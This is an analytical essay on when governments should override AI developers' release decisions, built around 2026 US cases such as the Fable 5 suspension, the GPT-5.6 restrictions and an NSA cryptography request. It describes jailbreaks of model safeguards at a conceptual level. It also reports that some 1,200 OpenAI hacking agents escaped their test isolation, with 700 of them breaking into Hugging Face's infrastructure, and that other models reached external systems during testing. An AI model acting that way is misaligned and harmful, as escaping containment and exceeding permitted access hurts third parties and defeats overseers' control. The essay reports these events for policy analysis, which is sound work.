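# When governments should override an AI developer's release decision, and how such interventions fail

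## What it means to override a release decision

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether, when and to whom to make a system available, and with what safeguards. An override occurs when a government replaces this choice with its own, either through a binding order or through a request that the developer cannot safely refuse. The subject drew wide attention in June 2026, when the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Both were frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that were among the most capable of their time.

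Few laws are written specifically for such cases. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping a system.

A few public bodies come up often in these disputes. The US Commerce Department controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, largely under voluntary agreements with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute does similar testing for the British government. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

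### Forms of release

A developer can give different degrees of access to a model. It can keep the model entirely to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. It can offer hosted access, where the model runs on the developer's or its cloud partners' computers and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the image generator Midjourney v7 as an example of the app and Claude 4 as an example of the API. The developer can also publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, for anyone to download and run, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. A limited release gives a chosen group of users access before, or instead of, general availability.

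Hosted access, which the researcher Shevlane calls structured access, is reversible. It lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A government can use the same control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that customers can lose a commercially hosted model to an administrative order at any time, without notice and usually without a remedy under their contracts. But cutting off access does not recover what users have already obtained from the model, such as a list of flaws in a bank's software.

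*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional". Once copies circulate, the developer cannot see who uses them or for what, and cannot roll the release back. It can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further, and then share the result. A government cannot easily contain the model either. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Officials would therefore have to police all the hardware capable of running it.

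An override therefore has to come before open weights are released to do much good. This makes waiting for better evidence riskier, but an open release can still be the right decision. Tse and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, which itself releases open models, describe real benefits of open release, since outsiders can audit the model and security teams can adapt it and run it on their own machines. They add that the largest open models still take substantial computing power and skill to serve and modify, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors.

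### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops people from using a model for harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests and reviews past use for patterns of abuse. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block the model from answering when a request or an output looks harmful. Because classifiers can miss harmful requests as well as block innocent ones, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent. It calls this over-blocking the safety margin.

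A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks only unlock harmless behaviour that the safeguards blocked as a safety margin. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. No developer has a complete defence. The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though its experts now need more time to find one for certain models.

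How much a jailbreak matters depends on its added risk, which is the harm the system makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, using Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would be rated severe. The same result would be rated zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

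### Who decides by default

Without an override, developers decide whether to release their models, and the large ones do so under safety frameworks that they write and publish themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (such as helping to make a biological weapon) at which the company promises stronger protections. Nine include conditions for halting deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

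These promises bind a company only loosely, because it can rewrite them. Anthropic's first framework committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive reasoned that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the framework by the end of May. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still choose the thresholds.

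Developers sometimes withhold a model voluntarily, and the best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for defenders to find and repair the flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

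Anthropic itself expected the restraint to be short-lived. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that it described as its strongest ever. Perhaps the new safeguards were ready by then, but Anthropic had judged both the danger and the safeguards itself, in private and with competitors close behind. Situations like this lead people to ask for an outside check.

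### What counts as a known danger

A known danger is a specific way a system could cause serious harm, supported by evidence that the developer or the government already holds. Rumours and general unease about powerful AI do not qualify. The evidence comes in three grades: tests showing that a model has a dangerous capability, a demonstration that a safeguard fails, and harm that has already occurred.

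Mythos Preview shows that a demonstrated capability can be a known danger even when it falls below the developer's own thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, rates the overall risk of catastrophe as low. It states in a footnote that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to Anthropic's safety framework. An official who looked only at the company's formal commitments would have found no reason to act. But the model was a known danger because the route to harm was specific (finding and exploiting flaws in software that nearly everyone uses), the consequences could be serious, and Anthropic held the evidence. There was still no case for an override, since Anthropic had already held the model back.

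The report that led to the June 2026 order is a hard example of a failed safeguard. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguard with a way of prompting that made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the added risk was close to nil and the finding was not a known danger. However, Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the government, as Perez notes, disclosed no specific national-security finding to compare with the company's tests. A bypass of unknown reach is a good reason for urgent testing, but it is not by itself a known danger. If it were, the AI Security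 Institute's findings would mean that nearly every model on the market is a known danger.

Harm that an AI system has already caused is better evidence about the conditions in which it happened than about other uses of the system. In July 2026, by Perez's account, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, with safeguards reduced. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they found a way to communicate and broke out, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. From then on, the danger of running those agents in that test was known, but the incident is weaker evidence about a hosted product with its safeguards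 switched on. Because OpenAI had not released anything, a government whose powers began at release would also have had no decision to override.

### The range of overrides

The mildest override is a delay before release, usually to allow time for testing. The next mildest is to restrict the release to certain users, such as approved companies or citizens of one country. A government can also require the developer to change the safeguards but otherwise leave the release alone. If the system is already available, the government can suspend it or force the developer to withdraw it permanently.

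In practice these remedies overlap. The June order formally limited access to certain users, but it became a suspension because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality. Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more innocent coding requests. The company presented this as joint work with the government, but its models were off the market during that work, so the new classifier was close to a compelled change. Officials who choose a remedy by its name may impose a harsher one than they intended.

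### Orders, pressured requests and cooperation

These differ in what happens to a developer that refuses. Refusing a binding order breaks the law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the June order a misunderstanding but said the company was complying. It also accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

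When a government genuinely cooperates with a developer, the developer still decides whether to release the model, so the government has not overridden its decision. For example, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model. The institute began a similar partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

A request backed by an implied threat is harder to recognise, because both sides have reasons to call it voluntary. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview "at their request". About 20 companies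 got access at first, and OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

No law required OpenAI to agree. An executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June set up voluntary testing of up to 30 days and stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. But the request came less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already pointed out that developers could legally release a model without government approval but knew they might face legal and financial backlash. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further and reads the export controls as an implicit threat to every later frontier model. De facto licensing means that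 developers in practice need government consent to release, though no law requires it. The think tank, a critic of the administration, infers the threat from the sequence of events. Still, GPT-5.6 can be treated as an override, because OpenAI had planned an open launch and gave it up when asked, having just watched a rival lose two products overnight.

Other cases are unclear. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give some 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *Report: White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). A month later, Anthropic added about 150 organisations after what it called close collaboration with the government and others. It is hard to tell from outside whether officials forced Anthropic to wait or were persuaded in the meantime.

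An official who learns of a danger has to decide whether the evidence justifies taking the release decision away from the developer, and whether the government can do so without making things worse. The official first has to judge whether the danger is serious enough to warrant intervention, and then whether the evidence is reliable, when the company holds most of it. Only then should the official consider which law gives the power to act, which remedy fits, and what the developer must do to have it lifted. At every stage the official may act too late or too early, choose the wrong target, or help the developer's competitors or political enemies.

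## The US interventions of 2026: Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and cryptography findings

US officials faced decisions of this kind at least three times in 2026. They made the first two while the government was still working out how to test new models.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set up voluntary testing before release. Axios reported that the order was delayed while officials argued for weeks about how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be. The final text left several agencies to design the testing protocol, so no protocol existed when Anthropic released its new models a week later.

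Anthropic said it had been working since about late April with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies on the approach behind the order, but it was also fighting the Pentagon in court. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts that after a dispute over contract terms, Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk".

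### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 was limited to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Anthropic rates the underlying model above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only Fable 5's safeguards therefore kept the public from using this ability.

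The company had doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before launch. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks. It still warned at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Within three days the government had learned of the report in which Amazon researchers described bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so officials had some reason to take the report seriously.

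On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of its concern.

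The focus on foreign nationals probably comes from export law. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains that US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. He thinks the department most likely used an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs an export licence for a given item. Such letters take effect without public consultation, though that doesn't settle whether this one was lawful. Rozenshtein calls the department's action the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

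The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for all customers within hours. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. In his version, as Rozenshtein relays it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model. Sacks said that when Anthropic refused, the government turned to export controls as a last resort. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

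Anthropic gave a very different account on the evening of the order. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said other public models could find them without a bypass.

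Fable refuses much routine security work as a safety margin, so a user can bypass its safeguards and still get only what other models provide on request. Anthropic says this is what happened with the Amazon technique, and that the technique got Fable to do nothing beyond that margin.

Its comparison tests point the same way. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were among the models that found the same vulnerabilities. The models that could also write the report's one piece of exploit code were:

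- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Moonshot's Kimi K2.7

The Kimi result matters for an export control because, if a Chinese model can already do this work, barring foreigners from Fable does not prevent them from doing it.

However, these tests show only that other models can match what Fable did in the Amazon report. They did not measure what the same technique would get from Fable on a harder target, where the underlying model should outperform the others. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The company had a strong interest in that conclusion, since it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing earlier in June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

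Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. On 12 June it described the finding as a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. It did not add until 30 June that, in one case, the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code is the part of the report closest to Sacks's "cyber weapon". If Haiku 4.5 can write it too, the phrase is a large exaggeration, but nobody could have judged that from the first statement.

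The dispute over what happened before the letter is harder to settle. Sacks says officials asked for a fix and Anthropic refused. Neither of Anthropic's two public statements mentions such a request. Both sides could be telling the truth if officials asked for a fix and Anthropic replied that there was nothing dangerous to fix. In that case, whether the refusal was reasonable or reckless depends on how serious the bypass was.

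### How the models came back

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. Officials probably accepted this more easily because the users were known organisations doing defensive work, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

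The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The public had had access to the model for three days before losing it for nineteen. The government kept some influence after the formal controls ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on giving Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

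Anthropic's new classifier still misses the Amazon technique in a small fraction of cases. The company says the model may answer in those cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit code in Anthropic's tests. If those results are right, the fix may do little more than change which model handles the request. Anthropic did not say how many more false alarms the new classifier causes.

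Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The verdict on the old safeguards is more striking, because CAISI belongs to the department that sent the letter. Either the department's testers were less worried than the officials behind the order, or the order was based on something the tests did not cover. However, the wording is Anthropic's, and the company had an incentive to present CAISI's view favourably.

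Along with the return of Fable, Anthropic announced several commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, with its own technical staff on hand during testing.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, and share new safeguards so that the government can test them independently.
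- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for official testing.
- It will work with other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The company described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and did not call them conditions for lifting the controls. It was drafting its severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It argued that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and asked for binding rules that applied equally to every frontier developer.

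### GPT-5.6

Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The government soon intervened in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but through a request rather than export controls.

OpenAI had been discussing the release of GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. Officials had already seen what the model could do. On 24 June OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. According to Axios' source, the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to know that its safeguards were adequate. On this account,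 the model's capability was enough to prompt the intervention, whereas in the Fable case officials had reacted to a report that a safeguard had failed.

OpenAI opened a limited preview of three versions of the model, called Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June. The government approved the partial return of Mythos 5 the same day. Two leading US developers were now supplying their most capable models only to customers whose identities the government knew.

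Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers first had to get government clearance, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that officials approved each partner by name. If officials did approve each name, they could veto a customer rather than just learn who had the model.

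OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, security defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the arrangement for a short time as the best route to a wide release. Altman told employees much the same in a memo and said he hoped to release the model broadly a couple of weeks later.

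He was roughly right. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the wide launch late on 7 July. News came on 8 July that the administration had lifted its restrictions, and the public got all three versions on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

Officials and journalists described the ending differently. The Next Web reported that the Commerce Department had approved the release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", because no company needs one. The June executive order confirms that no company needs approval, but it does not explain why officials were approving OpenAI's customers one by one.

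### The secret framework and the White House Accord

OpenAI pointed out in June that companies and officials were operating before the standards promised in the executive order were ready. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but kept it secret. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the government's handling of a model follows its own rules.

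The government may also have intervened in more releases than the two public cases, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than officials have disclosed and occasionally slows them down. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, though he does not oppose the government's role and praises its recent work with the companies. He also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he names neither the models nor his sources for this claim, so it is weaker evidence than the documented cases.

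The administration also sought voluntary commitments from the companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the White House set deadlines for the accord's commitments on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

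These deadlines concern how companies organise their safety work, not whether they may release a particular model. Officials have still invoked the Accord more broadly. On 5 December Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the administration's AI task force, said it was critical that developers act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that he was responding to a week of alarm about encryption.

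### The cryptography findings

Much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for today's computers to solve. Quantum computers could solve some of these problems if they become powerful enough, so the US standards agency NIST has issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in both kinds of cryptography.

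The companies had been discussing this privately with the government since the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied.

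The request became public on 3 December, when the New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

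By then the public was already getting confusing signals. On Monday 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. On Wednesday the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption immediately. *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some systems now in use. Eight large technology companies backed the call. On the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply over the following days.

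Part of the confusion arose because people mixed up Anthropic's published work on the post-quantum methods with the secret discoveries behind the NSA's warning, which concerned encryption in use now. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have said which standards are affected, or whether the weaknesses break them completely or only erode the mathematics behind them. Without those details, rumours spread online that banks would be exposed within days.

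OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. They added that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies said they would move most of their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and their critical systems sooner.

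The companies defended the research and did not mention a request to pause. They said they test models' code-breaking abilities before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and decided not to publish their methods, and they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Restricting access partly meets the NSA's reported wish for a small team, so the companies may have accepted part of the request while resisting a full pause.

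The cryptography request concerned research rather than the release of a model, so it was not strictly an override. Still, officials stepped in earlier each time, after release with Fable 5, just before release with GPT-5.6, and now during research on unreleased models. The disagreement was also different. Anthropic denied that the Fable jailbreak was dangerous, whereas here the companies had reported the weaknesses themselves and, if the press accounts are right, disagreed with officials about whether to keep looking for more.

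On 8 December the NSA disputed reports of the request and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The evidence that the agency made the request comes from unnamed sources, but the New York Times and Axios gave broadly matching accounts, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not deny them in their joint statement.

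## Deciding whether the government should step in

US officials did not publish the standard they applied in any of these interventions. A defensible standard has to require officials to explain why the developer's judgment might be wrong and to show that an order would do more good than harm.

The argument for overrides has four premises: a developer bears only part of the harm its model causes, it faces competitive pressure to release, the threat of damages cannot deter it from risking a loss it could never pay, and the people at risk did not consent. All four are partly right, but each faces a serious objection.

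### Who bears the harm

If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the loss. The developer may lose some customers or face a lawsuit, but it keeps the revenue from the release. A release can therefore profit the developer even when it does society more harm than good. Outsiders can also suffer before a release. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) describes several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers got into external systems during testing.

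However, a developer also captures only part of the good its model does. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found by the model in a single release. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits from those fixes, and most of them pay Anthropic nothing. A company that looks only at its own profits could therefore release too little as well as too much. The first premise shows that the developer's calculation of its own profits is an unreliable guide, but officials still have to weigh the specific danger against the specific benefits.

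### Competition

A company that spends another month on testing may lose customers to one that does not. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for dropping its pledge to pause. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, predicts that competitive pressure will increase as AI speeds up its own development. A rule that binds every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious.

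Developers sometimes resist competitive pressure, though. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and in September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a new Astra model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). These cases show that developers can resist this pressure, but not that they usually do. Companies announce the releases they cancel for safety reasons, but have little reason to disclose their doubts about the ones they go ahead with.

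Competition is a better argument for a common rule than for an order against one developer. If rivals are so close that a developer cannot risk waiting, they will probably offer the same capability soon, and stopping one model will prevent little harm.

### When lawsuits are not enough

If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a financial reason to be careful and officials would have less reason to intervene. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) sets out four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

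Lawsuits work better when private parties know more than officials, because the threat of damages leaves the choice of precautions to the people who understand them. A developer knows far more than the government about how its model behaves. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, says that the government lacks the access, methods and specialists to evaluate frontier models by itself. But the government has classified intelligence about hostile states and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons. The gap is also narrower when a danger is already known, because officials only have to judge one route to harm for which evidence exists, rather than foresee everything that could go wrong with a model.

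A company's ability to pay matters most when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose a company worth $20 billion plans a release with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The company can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $200 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion in expected harm.

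The leading developers are much richer than this. At its 2026 valuation, Anthropic could compensate the victims of most cyberattacks. But a valuation is not cash, and it would probably collapse after a disaster. The third premise is therefore strong for a pandemic or an attack on a national power grid, and weak for a few minor software flaws like those in the Amazon report.

Developers have a high chance of escaping a lawsuit even for smaller harms. The victim of a cyberattack often cannot tell which tools the attacker used. Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken into its systems only because OpenAI traced them. A victim who did identify the model would still have to prove that the attacker could not have carried out the attack without it. Developers of hosted models can keep records that help, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, but the company holding the records would also be the defendant.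 With open weights, there may be no records.

Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than regulation, because courts only get involved after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator has to test harmless products too. But there are only about five frontier developers to regulate, by Khan's count, and a draft House bill implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Testing on this scale costs little compared with the losses that a serious attack could cause. An order that takes a useful model away from its users can cause losses much larger than the cost of testing, and officials have to count those losses separately.

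Shavell concluded that lawsuits are appropriate for ordinary accidents and direct rules for major hazards to health or the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), found that neither works perfectly and that using both is generally best for society. For AI, lawsuits can deal with faulty code or bad financial advice, but they are much less useful against untraceable attacks or catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. As Khan points out, liability also cannot undo a catastrophe. But Shavell was comparing lawsuits with standing safety rules, so his factors do not by themselves justify an emergency suspension.

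### Consent

People whose bank or hospital runs on flawed software have no say in whether a company releases a model that can exploit the flaw. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that private companies should not decide "what risks society should bear". OpenAI agrees in principle, stating in its proposal that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation.

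But people rarely consent individually to the risks that others impose on them, as when the state licenses drivers without asking pedestrians. Societies handle such risks through general laws, and an official who acts in secret and without a clear law has little better claim to public consent than the company does. The people who lose access to the model did not consent either, and many of those whom the US government cut off in June were foreigners who cannot vote in US elections. The need for public consent is therefore a better argument for a power that a legislature has defined and limited than for official discretion.

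### Officials have skewed incentives too

Officials also face only some of the consequences of their decisions. The public will blame them if they leave a model available and an attack follows, but if they suspend a harmless model, the losses fall on thousands of customers, and nobody counts the software flaws that security teams would have found with it. This encourages officials to be too cautious. Other pressures encourage leniency, such as a government's promise to win a technological race or its dependence on the company's products. Officials may also want to punish a developer they dislike.

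Officials may not know enough to decide well. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. It also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Officials may therefore act too late if they wait for certainty, or target the wrong problem if they act early.

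To justify an override, officials therefore need both evidence that developers make mistakes and a reason to think their order would improve matters.

### Added risk and the cost test

An order is worth imposing when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the harm it does. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the danger is real.
- h is the harm per day if it is real.
- s is the share of that harm that the order would prevent.
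- c is the cost of the order per day.

The government should restrict the model when p × h × s is greater than c.

Suppose a jailbreak has a 20 per cent chance of letting criminals do $50 million of damage a day, and suspending the model would cost its users and others $5 million a day. These figures are invented. If the suspension would prevent 90 per cent of the damage, its expected benefit is 0.2 × $50 million × 0.9, or $9 million a day. This exceeds the $5 million cost, so the government should suspend the model.

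Now suppose that other tools offer the same capability. Most of the criminals would switch to them, and the suspension would prevent only 10 per cent of the damage. The expected benefit would fall to $1 million a day, and the suspension would no longer be worthwhile. More evidence that the jailbreak works would not change this, because even if officials were certain of it, the suspension would prevent only $5 million of damage a day, which equals its cost.

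This is why added risk, which enters the calculation through s, is so important. The share also falls if attackers already have what they wanted or can easily get around the order.

Much of the dispute over Fable 5 was about s. Anthropic's comparison tests suggested that s was close to zero for the tasks in the Amazon report. Krikorian argues more broadly that the models' abilities were already spreading. He cites the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. He also notes that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released capable open models at about the time of the ban. He accepts that none of this proves parity with Mythos. Ten attempts are also too few to separate the two models reliably, and Mythos Preview was an earlier model than the one behind Fable 5.

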